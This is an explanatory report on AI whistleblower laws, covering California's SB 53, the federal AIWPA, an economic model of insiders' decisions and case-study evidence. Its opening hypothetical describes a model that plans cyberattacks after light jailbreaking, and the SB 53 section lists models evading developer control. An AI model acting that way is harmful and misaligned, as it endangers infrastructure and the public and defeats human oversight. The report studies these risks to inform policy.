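# AI whistleblower laws as a way for governments to learn about risks inside AI companies

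## What AI insiders know and what whistleblower laws do

AI whistleblower laws protect people who work for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and report dangers or wrongdoing at their company, mainly by forbidding the employer to punish them. California has had such a law, SB 53, since January 2026, and a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), has been before Congress since May 2025. Some lawyers in AI policy now defend these laws mainly as a way for governments to learn about risks that only a company's own staff can see. Whistleblower laws are usually defended as fair to workers and as a way to help the authorities catch lawbreakers.

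Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose new model beats its competitors on a wide range of tests. During a routine internal safety evaluation, staff find that the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards). The evaluators believe that such attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under heavy pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, puts the model on the market, and publicly misstates the test results.

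The people who know the truth are presumably the evaluators, the engineers who built the weak safeguards and the managers who approved the release. Customers and the government do not know, and it is hard to see how the government would find out. The test took place inside the company, and American law mostly does not require companies to hand over such results. An interested official would start with the company's public statement, which is false. Few officials could check it by testing the model themselves. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies. More generally, most of the available information about developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025),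 a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested.

In this report, "nonpublic safety information" means facts known only inside an AI company about the risks of its AI system or how it handles them. The two such facts in the example are that the model can mount serious cyberattacks and that the company knew this when it told the public otherwise. A skilled outsider or a criminal with access to the released model might discover the first fact. But outside testing cannot establish what the company knew when it released the model. That requires the test report or a person who has read it.

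Suppose one of the evaluators confidentially reports the results to a government agency, and the company fires the evaluator for it. Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, doubt that the evaluator would have any legal recourse, because it is unclear whether the company broke a law. An evaluator who knows this may well decide not to report the results.

### The parts of a whistleblower law

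The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) describes whistleblowers generally as employees who report misconduct or illegal activity by their employers. A whistleblower law forbids the employer to retaliate against them, which means to punish them for making a report, whether by dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, harassment or any other means. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation.

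Besides banning retaliation, most of these laws name who may receive a report and give the employee a remedy. Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, for example, an employer may not discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a whistleblower for a lawful report. The Act covers reports to the Treasury Secretary, the Attorney General, federal regulators and law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to newspapers. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Secretary of Labor, and can sue in federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days.

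Some statutes lack one of these parts. For example, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits retaliation but gives victims no means of seeking relief, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

A whistleblower law encourages employees to report by changing what they expect to happen if they do. When an employer fires one person for a report, other employees learn to keep quiet, and the ban on retaliation exists largely to prevent that. The law does not compel employees to speak or companies to open their files.

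Where the report goes matters as much as whether the law protects it. Wilson and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure:

- **Internal:** the employee tells someone within the organisation.
- **Governmental:** the employee tells a public body, such as the regulator for the industry.
- **Public:** the employee tells anyone else, most often the press.

An internal report can be the quickest way to get a fault repaired, and it spares the company the cost and embarrassment of exposure. But the government learns nothing from it unless the company passes the information on. In the cyberattack example, the managers already have the results, so a further internal report would tell them little. Public disclosure informs the government, but also competitors and would-be attackers. Some insiders still lean towards it. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee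 thought that going anonymously to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel had one existed.

### The default position in the United States

No federal statute protects private employees in general from retaliation for whistleblowing. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular sectors, such as railroads and food companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces more than 20 federal whistleblower laws, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection*. The tech industry has no dedicated statute, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes, so its employees must fit their complaints into laws written for something else, such as workplace safety or securities fraud. State law offers some further protection. For AI companies, most of which have their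 headquarters in California, the most important provision is Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to a government agency or inside the company. Judge-made doctrine also typically forbids employers to fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with such a doctrine, but add that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* is somewhat more hopeful about how much the doctrine covers, but acknowledges that even a whistleblower with a lawyer will often struggle to predict whether it applies.

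Most of this protection depends on the company having broken a law. The evaluator in the example might be able to point to a violation because the company lied. Wilson and colleagues describe an argument that a company commits securities fraud when it fails to meet its public safety commitments, because it has misled its investors. They also note that this argument wouldn't apply to a company that built an equally dangerous model but made no commitments, since it would have misled nobody. Employees of that company would have less protection than employees of the company that lied.

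### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI employees had made the same complaint a year earlier. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

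The letter came weeks after press reports on OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff could lose vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign his agreement. He and Ziegler organised the letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders.

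The signatories wanted four commitments from the companies:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture in which staff can raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
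- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the boldest, but the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first.

They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". This was true of the law that covered most of them, which is why the cyberattack example is awkward, but it was not true of every statute. Federal civil servants, for example, were already protected when they reported a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law.

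The letter contains very little nonpublic safety information. It lists broad categories of risk, from entrenched inequality to the loss of control over autonomous systems, but describes no particular test, model or incident. It is therefore much stronger evidence that insiders felt unable to speak than of what they would have said. The signatories wanted to be able to hold companies accountable to the public, not just to government, and they asked the companies for commitments rather than asking a legislature for a law.

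OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Its spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. Google did not comment. AIWI credits the episode with influencing two later bills, SB 53 and the AIWPA. Both cover some dangers that don't involve breaking a law. SB 53 has passed, but the AIWPA, a federal bill, was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

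### Whistleblower law as a source of information

If a danger can be lawful, protecting people who report it must serve some purpose besides catching lawbreakers. Bullock and Arnold draw that conclusion in their guide for the Institute for Law & AI, where they call AI whistleblower laws "essentially an information-gathering authority". Such an authority is any legal power or rule that a government uses to obtain facts it needs, including audits and compulsory incident reports. On their account, whistleblower laws qualify because they give people who already hold important facts more incentive to come forward.

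"Authority" is a slightly loose term for what a whistleblower law gives the government. An agency with audit powers can pick a company and demand an answer, but an agency that suspects the cyberattack problem cannot use a whistleblower law to check. It can only wait for somebody to come forward, and the government can influence but not control what people report and when.

Bullock and Arnold offer three reasons for relying on such laws anyway. One is that they place a low burden on companies. A bill like the AIWPA does not delay releases or prescribe safety practices, and an employer complies by not retaliating. They suggest this may be why libertarian-minded commentators such as Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball reacted favourably to SB 53. This holds for a carefully drawn law, but Bullock and Arnold warn that a law protecting every disclosure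 about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away its staff. Bommasani and colleagues add that if the law covers contractors and other third parties, developers may have to build extra reporting channels.

Expertise also matters, because the people who helped to create a model are often the only ones able to recognise its risks. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) makes the same point and supports it with figures from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. Those figures should be read with some care, because an accountant who finds a forged invoice knows what it is, while an evaluator who thinks a model could cripple a power grid is making a forecast, and a competent colleague may disagree.

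Their remaining reason is that the government has few other ways to learn about risks inside AI companies. In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold described its other information-gathering authorities over AI as "almost nonexistent". That description became less accurate three months later, when California enacted SB 53, which is a transparency law as well as a whistleblower law. They expected insiders to remain a key source however far the other powers grew, and cited the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates a well-understood industry and has still awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because the SEC pays its informants and has a large body of law to enforce, and a law that only bans retaliation provides neither.

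The cyberattack example is a better argument for the same conclusion. If the law had required the company to report its test results, a company willing to mislead the public might have given the government the same false account. Audits and mandatory reports depend heavily on what the company chooses to show, but an insider can contradict the company's account.

### What would count as success

Bullock and Arnold (2025) also accept the older justifications. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California study, they credit whistleblower protections with shielding employees who act in good faith, enabling law enforcement, and giving the government access to vital information about risks. A single statute can serve all of these purposes, so advocates seldom need to choose between them. But evaluating whether such a law works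 requires choosing a purpose, because each one is tested differently.

If the purpose is fairness, the law succeeds when employees who report honestly keep their jobs or recover what they lost, whether or not the government learned anything new. On the law-enforcement view, the measure of success is the number of violations found and stopped. Beri and Baker (2026) reflect this view in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* when they call whistleblower programmes a promising tool for uncovering noncompliance with AI regulations. A warning about a lawful danger does not add to that number, however grave the danger.

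Under the information-gathering view, a report about lawful conduct counts as much as a report of lawbreaking. But the test is stricter in another way, because the government must learn something it did not already know, early enough to act on it, and some official must be able to understand and use it. Bullock and Arnold suggest in their comments that how a report is handled once it arrives may matter even more than protection from retaliation.

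A law can treat an employee fairly and still fail to inform the government, or the reverse. Suppose the evaluator reports the cyberattack results, loses the job, and wins it back in court three years later, but nobody at the agency has read the report. The law has treated the evaluator fairly, though slowly, and the government has learned nothing. Now suppose that officials act on the report within a week and the company repairs the model, but the evaluator never works in the industry again. The government has the information, but the law has not protected the employee, and other evaluators who see this may be less willing to report what they find.

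## How an insider weighs the cost of speaking

An evaluator who has found a serious danger has to decide whether to report it without knowing how the agency, the employer or a court will respond. The report might get the danger fixed and bring a reward, but the evaluator might also be fired, be sued and spend months worrying.

### A rule for the decision

The rule below is this report's own summary of that choice. An insider reports when:

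aV + R > q[r(L − wD) + T] + K

The left side is what the insider expects to gain. V is the value the insider puts on someone acting on the danger, roughly the most money the insider would give up to make that happen. It is in money because the other amounts in the rule are too. The chance that the report leads someone to act is a, and R is the reward the insider can expect.

The right side is the expected cost. The employer identifies the insider with probability q and then retaliates with probability r, in which case the insider loses L. An insider who suffers retaliation can bring a claim, with probability w of winning and recovering D, so wD is subtracted from L. T is the expected cost of a lawsuit by the company, for example over a breach of contract. The company must identify the insider before it can retaliate or sue, so q multiplies both terms. K covers legal advice and personal strain,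 which the insider bears even if the company never identifies them.

Different legal provisions change different terms:

| Provision | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Fines or criminal penalties for employers who retaliate | r falls |
| An easier burden of proof, or a presumption that punishment soon after a report is retaliation | w rises |
| Back pay and compensation for lost equity | D rises |
| Temporary permission to stay for foreign staff whose visa depends on the job | L falls |
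| A ban on contracts that forbid protected reports, and immunity from lawsuits over them | T falls |
| Anonymous and confidential channels | q falls |
| An advice service for people considering a report | K falls |
| A share of the penalty for the whistleblower | R rises |
| Technical experts at the agency, and deadlines for its reply | a rises |

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide written for AIWI, recommends most of these provisions. The advice service and the rewards come from Beri and Baker's proposals for an AI whistleblower office. A plain ban on retaliation works mainly by raising w. Without a ban, the insider usually has no claim to win, so even a large D would not help.

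### A worked example

Ganz and Koch put the median self-reported total pay of engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Suppose the evaluator earns that much and retaliation would cost two years of pay, so L is $1,114,000. For simplicity, T and K are zero.

Suppose also that the company has an 80% chance of identifying the evaluator and, if it does, a 60% chance of retaliating. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. If the evaluator has no legal claim, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.6 × $1,114,000, or $534,720. A 50% chance of recovering the full loss in court halves that. If an anonymous channel also cuts the chance of identification to 20%, the expected loss falls to an eighth of the original.

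| Situation | q | r | w | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | $534,720 |
| Even chance of full recovery | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $267,360 |
| Anonymity, but no legal claim | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | $133,680 |
| Anonymity and an even chance of full recovery | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $66,840 |

Anonymity reduces the expected loss more than the legal claim does here, but only because of the numbers chosen. A claim that always succeeded and repaid everything would cut the expected loss to zero. Still, the table may make the legal claim look better than it is. An evaluator with a claim but no anonymity has a 52% chance of suffering no retaliation, a 24% chance of losing $1,114,000 and winning it back, and a 24% chance of losing it for good. The average loss is $267,360, but a person with a mortgage may care much more about the worst outcome than the average. Even an evaluator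 who wins has to live without the money until the case ends.

Money may not repair the damage either. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, a review of the law and economics of the subject, conclude that American anti-retaliation laws have done little to encourage reports. They attribute this to the irrevocable harm that reporting usually does to a whistleblower's reputation and working relationships, at least once the whistleblower's name is public. In the terms of the rule, D is smaller than L even when the whistleblower wins completely in court.

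The evaluator then compares the expected loss with aV, the chance that someone acts on the report multiplied by the value the evaluator places on that action. If the chance is one in ten, an unprotected evaluator would have to value action at more than $5.3 million for reporting to be worthwhile. If it is one in two, about $1.1 million is enough. In this example, an agency's reputation for acting on reports encourages reporting more than the right to sue does.

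### Who changes their mind when the law changes

Suppose that an engineer, an evaluator and a team leader all know about the cyberattack results and face the costs in the table. After allowing for the chance that nobody acts on a report, the engineer values reporting at $50,000, the evaluator at $400,000 and the team leader at $900,000. With no protection, only the team leader reports. If insiders have a 50% chance of recovering their losses in full, the evaluator reports too. Adding anonymity lowers the expected loss to $66,840, but the engineer still doesn't report because the loss exceeds $50,000.

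The law changed one decision out of three. It treated the team leader more fairly, but the government would have received that report anyway. Some people do speak without protection, as Daniel Kokotajlo did after leaving OpenAI. A whistleblower law gives the government new information only through people like the evaluator, for whom the expected gain from speaking outweighs the expected harm only once the law reduces that harm. A modest reform could produce many reports, and a generous one almost none, depending on how many insiders are in that position, and nobody knows that number for AI companies.

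Stronger legal protection may also change which dangers get reported. Other things being equal, people who needed protection before they would speak expected less good to come from speaking than those who spoke without it. Some of them will have seen a less serious danger, and others will have had less faith that anyone would respond. So a better law could bring in more reports and a larger share of minor ones, and the agency would need staff who can tell the serious reports from the minor ones.

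A whistleblower law can affect even insiders who would have spoken anyway, because it can change whom they tell. Channels differ in how likely they are to lead to action and in what the insider risks by using them. A team leader who would otherwise have called a journalist may go to a government agency if the law protects only reports made there, and officials may then learn the details sooner and in confidence.

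### Uncertainty about the law

Insiders act on what they believe about the law, which may differ from what a court would later decide. Suppose a statute covers the evaluator's report, and people it covers have a 50% chance of recovering their full loss. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 50% chance that the statute applies, the evaluator's estimate of w is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the expected loss is $401,040 instead of $267,360. This doubt adds $133,680 to the expected cost of speaking, although the evaluator's legal rights are the same.

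The Institute for Law & AI expects a clearer statute to bring forward some people who already had protection. It suggests that an employee covered by California law or judge-made doctrine might be more likely to report after seeing a news item about a new law that plainly protects that kind of disclosure. This is only a prediction, but the mechanism is plausible, and making the law clearer would place little burden on companies.

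Doubt about whether a contract is enforceable also raises the cost of reporting. The institute points out that a non-disclosure agreement can strongly deter insiders even when a court might refuse to enforce it. If an insider has $1 million of vested equity and sees a 10% chance that the company could lawfully take it for breach of contract, T rises by $100,000. With an 80% chance of identification, that adds $80,000 to the cost of reporting. The insider may also have to pay a lawyer to estimate that 10% chance.

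AI insiders can be unsure of the facts as well as the law. Beri and Baker give the example of an employee who must judge, before a system has been released or used, whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the company is developing a high-risk system. They suggest that an AI whistleblower office could include a body that answers such questions for people who are still deciding whether to report. Ganz and Koch propose the cheaper measure of requiring companies to tell employees about their rights, either on workplace posters or in a yearly notice that staff must acknowledge.

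Mistakes about the law can also encourage reports. An employee who wrongly believes a statute protects them may report a danger, lose their job and have no legal remedy. The government gains that report, but it may lose later ones once colleagues see what happened and expect less protection themselves.

### Whether anyone will act

Ganz and Koch say the primary deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that no action will follow. Protection from retaliation does not directly change that belief. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this problem mathematically in Britain's National Health Service, where thirty years of inquiries have found the same pattern of ignored warnings and punished staff.

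In Ercole's model, an employee who reports pays a personal cost c. If management validates the report, which means accepting and investigating it, the employee gains a benefit B. If management rejects it, the employee suffers a punishment P. With a probability π of validation, the expected result of reporting is πB − (1 − π)P − c, compared with zero for silence. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only when:

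π > (P + c) / (B + P)

If the benefit to an employee of a validated report is three times the punishment for a rejected one, and the personal burden of reporting is negligible, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of validation is above 25%. Halving the punishment lowers that threshold to about 14%. But if the employee is sure that management will reject the report, any burden at all is enough to keep them silent.

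In this model, an insider is punished only when management rejects the report. The rule at the start of this section treats punishment and rejection separately, so an insider can get a danger fixed and still lose the job. Beri and Baker's cases give some support for treating them separately, since all 30 whistleblowers eventually succeeded and most suffered retaliation, though some of the retaliation may have come before the success.

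Ercole's main argument is that colleagues who privately believe a whistleblower may still stay silent. Management is more likely to believe a report when other staff support it, but a colleague who gives evidence also invites questions about their own conduct. If the problem is widespread, nearly everyone who could confirm it has something to lose by doing so. If they stay silent, management has little reason to investigate.

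Job protection for the whistleblower does not change this, because the punishment P affects the whistleblower's decision but not those of colleagues or managers. Lowering P can persuade more people to report without making anyone more likely to listen. Ercole concludes that a policy should be judged by the number of validated investigations rather than the number of reports. He proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer cartel members.

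This is a theoretical result about internal reports in hospitals, and Ercole does not test it on data. How well it applies to AI probably depends on what the insider knows. The model has an exception for violations so serious and so easy for outsiders to verify that management cannot dismiss them. A released AI model that can carry out cyberattacks might come close to that exception, if the agency has the staff to test it. But proof of what the company knew may have to come from the people who ran the tests or approved the launch, who have the most to fear from an investigation.

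A study by Kuang, Lee and Qin, cited by Bigus and Momsen, examined 770 external reports of financial misconduct at listed American companies between 2004 and 2014 and found that 237, or 31%, were substantiated. That share is only a loose guide to the chance that an agency will act on a report, because an agency can investigate a report that it never substantiates and can fail to act on one that is true.

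### What thirty whistleblowers had to overcome

Beri and Baker looked at what real whistleblowers had weighed. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. Nearly three-quarters took place in the United States. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on a case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields of data. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range from the number of cases they could confirm to that number plus all the unclear ones.

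At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, most of them mid-level employees or executives. Their average age was 45, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. At least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Half first reported it inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside.

Beri and Baker found moral motives in at least 26 of the 30 cases (87%). The evidence in the other four was unclear, so they found nobody who clearly lacked a moral motive. At least a third of the people also bore a grudge, and 27% had some financial incentive.

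Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and said nothing. They also point to Kesselheim and colleagues' 2010 study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism even though they stood to receive a share of the money the government recovered.

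The decision rule suggests another reason for caution about the 87% figure, which describes people who spoke under the laws of their time. When insiders have much to lose by speaking and little chance of reward, only those who care a great deal will speak. A sample of whistleblowers will therefore look highly principled, whatever their silent colleagues are like. A law that reduced the risk might attract people with weaker or more mixed motives.

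Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, at 27–37%, followed by unjust dismissal, at 20–30%. Four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. The worked example's 60% chance of retaliation falls within Beri and Baker's range, but it is probably too high for the chance of losing two years of pay, because many of these people suffered retaliation less costly than dismissal. At 25%, the unprotected evaluator's expected loss would be $222,800.

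Beri and Baker also recorded what might have held each person back:

| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 40% | 17% | 43% |
| Fear of legal consequences | 17% | 40% | 43% |
| Concern about harm to the organisation | 7% | 83% | 10% |

Social pressure, retaliation and doubt about action were each present in about 70% of the cases with a clear answer, so they are too close to rank, especially with so many unclear cases. This gives little support to Ganz and Koch's claim that doubt about action is the primary deterrent, but it suggests that doubt matters about as much as retaliation, which gets most of the attention in legislation. Social pressure is the hardest of the three for a law to relieve, because courts can't make colleagues treat someone warmly. Beri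 and Baker expect it to be severe in the AI industry, which is small and close-knit.

The sample has serious biases, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. All the whistleblowers succeeded, and all were well known enough to appear on a public list. Only four sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to anonymous whistleblowers seldom becoming famous. Dramatic retaliation may also help make a case famous. If so, the true rate would be lower than 57%.

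The larger problem is that everyone in the sample spoke. The table lists obstacles that 30 people overcame, but not how many others those obstacles deterred. Measuring that would require comparing these people with insiders who knew about similar wrongdoing and stayed silent. Beri and Baker collected some information on such colleagues but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

The worked example set strain at zero, but half of the 26 whistleblowers in Kesselheim and colleagues' study reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. For a well-protected insider, strain could be the largest remaining harm. If the evaluator valued legal fees and strain together at $66,840, they would double the lowest expected loss in the example.

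### Why the motive matters for policy

The rule multiplies V by the chance of action, which assumes that the insider cares about results. But some people report because they could not live with having kept quiet, and they get what they want by speaking, whether or not anyone acts on the report.

Suppose two evaluators each value what they want from a report at $600,000, and both see a one-in-ten chance that anyone will act on it. The first wants results, expects a gain of $60,000, and stays silent even with the strongest protection in the example. The second wants a clear conscience, which doesn't depend on anyone acting, and so gains the full $600,000 and reports even without protection. A more responsive agency could change only the first evaluator's decision.

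Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, turn competing psychological theories of why employees blow the whistle into rules of behaviour. The regulator in their model does not know which kind of person it is dealing with. They examine how readily it should respond to tip-offs and how heavily it should punish the wrongdoers it catches through them. The best policy depends on which theory is right, but it generally involves neither the highest possible penalties nor the routine pursuit of every complaint, even when pursuing a complaint costs the regulator nothing.

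That last result is surprising, because a free investigation would seem always worth having. The explanation must be that employees and companies both respond to what they expect the regulator to do. The decision rule can illustrate this, although these examples are not Heyes and Kapur's own. An employee with a grudge may value a report more when the penalty is heavier, so harsh penalties and automatic investigations could attract complaints about trivial matters. An employee who wants the danger fixed but likes their colleagues may be less willing to report if the penalty could close the company.

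Only two of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were clearly worried about harming their organisation, although anyone silenced by that worry would not be in the sample. At least 40% worried that no one would act, which should not trouble a person who only wants a clear conscience. Many also moved from internal to external channels, as one would expect of people who wanted action. A desire for results therefore seems to have been common, which strengthens the case for funding an agency's ability to respond.

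Motives can also affect how much wrongdoing there is to report. Arce, in *Corporate Virtue*, models a large organisation in which employees choose whether to watch their colleagues and whether to break the rules. An employee who catches a violation may be treated as a hero, while one who watches colleagues who have done nothing wrong looks like a rat. An employee who fails to watch suffers when a violation occurs, either from the harm it does or from guilt by association. In the basic version of the model, the share of employees who break the rules is:

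(cost of looking like a rat + cost of watching) / (hero's reward + cost of looking like a rat + harm from silence)

In Arce's model, suppose employees lose 2 by looking like a rat and 1 by watching colleagues, gain 3 by being a hero, and lose 1 by staying silent. Half of them then break the rules. If they lose 4 by staying silent, because they feel the harm more keenly, the share falls to a third. A heavier penalty for violations doesn't change the share, because employees respond by watching each other less. Arce argues that punishment does affect violations once employees learn over time and act as both watchers and potential violators, but the right punishment still depends on why people report and how the organisation treats them.

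A related worry is that paying people might weaken their moral reasons for speaking. In the rule, R would then lower V instead of simply adding to it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to blow the whistle and did not substantially displace the motives that came from expecting others' approval or disapproval. Beri and Baker, drawing on a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier, describe the experimental evidence as conflicting but still judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. Their own cases provide little evidence on this, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

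## Which dangers an insider may report

A whistleblower law protects only reports on certain subjects. The laws and bills that matter most for American AI companies use three main tests. Section 1102.5 protects reports that someone has broken a law. SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger, but only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". The AIWPA, Illinois's general whistleblower law and the federal law for civil servants refer to a "substantial and specific danger", which can be much less serious than a catastrophe.

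The table below gives the wording that determines which dangers an insider may report. The SB 53 wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, and the AIWPA wording comes from U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the bill as introduced. The Institute for Law & AI quotes the key phrases of the Illinois and federal statutes.

| Law or bill | What the report must concern | What the insider must believe |
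|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | A violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation | "reasonable cause to believe" |
| SB 53 | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, if it comes from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | "reasonable cause to believe" |
| Illinois's general law | An activity that "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | "good faith belief" |
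| Federal law for civil servants | A "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | "reasonably believe" |
| AIWPA | "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger", a violation of federal law, or a security lapse | "reasonably believes" |

The Illinois and civil-service laws protect reports of lawbreaking too, so for them the danger test is an addition.

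### SB 53's catastrophic-risk test

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size and kind. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. A fall in the value of shares does not count towards the billion. All of the harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

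- it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in a substantially similar form outside an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

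The cyberattack example from the start of this report probably fails this test on both the size of the harm and human supervision. The evaluators expect tens of millions of dollars in damage, less than a tenth of the amount required. They also think the attacks could cripple critical infrastructure, and a long power cut might kill more than 50 people, but an evaluator would need some grounds for expecting that many deaths. Even with such grounds, a criminal who jailbreaks the model and tells it what to attack is supervising it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a later analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the definition excludes any cyberattack that a human directs, however large.

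Commentary from spring 2025 describes a draft of the law and can mislead on this point. The institute's earlier guide gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, a number the legislature halved before passing the bill. The draft also listed cyberattacks as a separate pathway, but the enacted text covers only those without meaningful human supervision. The final law is therefore broader than the draft for most dangers but narrower for cyberattacks.

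The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up slowly. The Legal 500 mentions chatbots that flatter users and encourage their delusions, which can contribute to mental health crises. If such conversations led to several hundred deaths over a year, each death would probably be a separate incident, far below the threshold. (The deaths would also be excluded because this kind of conversation is not a listed pathway.) LawAI raises the same problem for any model that threatens hundreds of lives through different channels at different times.

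LawAI also objects to the numerical threshold, because it implies that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report to the government, even if the company is ignoring the risk. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

### Reporting a broken rule instead of a danger

SB 53 makes more reportable than its danger test suggests, because it also gives developers rules to follow, and breaking one of them is a violation of law. Any employee who reports a violation of law has the protection of section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people who don't work on safety. An employee can therefore report that:

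- a frontier developer has made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk;
- a frontier developer has not told California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or has not told a suitable authority within 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
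- a frontier developer has released a new model without the required transparency report, in which a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- a large developer has broken its frontier AI framework, the published document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, or has misrepresented its compliance with it.

LawAI regards this as the law's major success. It lets employees correct what their company has told the public, although only by going to the authorities. It also gives the government information about dangers indirectly, since an employee can hardly show that a claim about test results is false without describing the real results.

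These rules partly fix a weakness in the securities-fraud argument, which is that a company cannot mislead investors about safety commitments it never made. A large developer in California must now publish a framework and follow it. But the developer writes the framework and can keep it vague, which makes it harder to violate.

The ban on false statements has the same gap as the danger test, because it applies to statements about catastrophic risk. In the cyberattack example, the company lied about human-directed attacks that might cost tens of millions of dollars. If those attacks are not a catastrophic risk, the lie may not violate the ban. The evaluator would then need to argue that the company misrepresented its compliance with its framework, or look for a violation of some other law.

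There is also an exception for statements the company made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exception among the changes to the bill. Managers who repeated the results of a badly designed test might not have broken any rule. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that they did, but an engineer who has seen the true results may not know whether the managers saw them.

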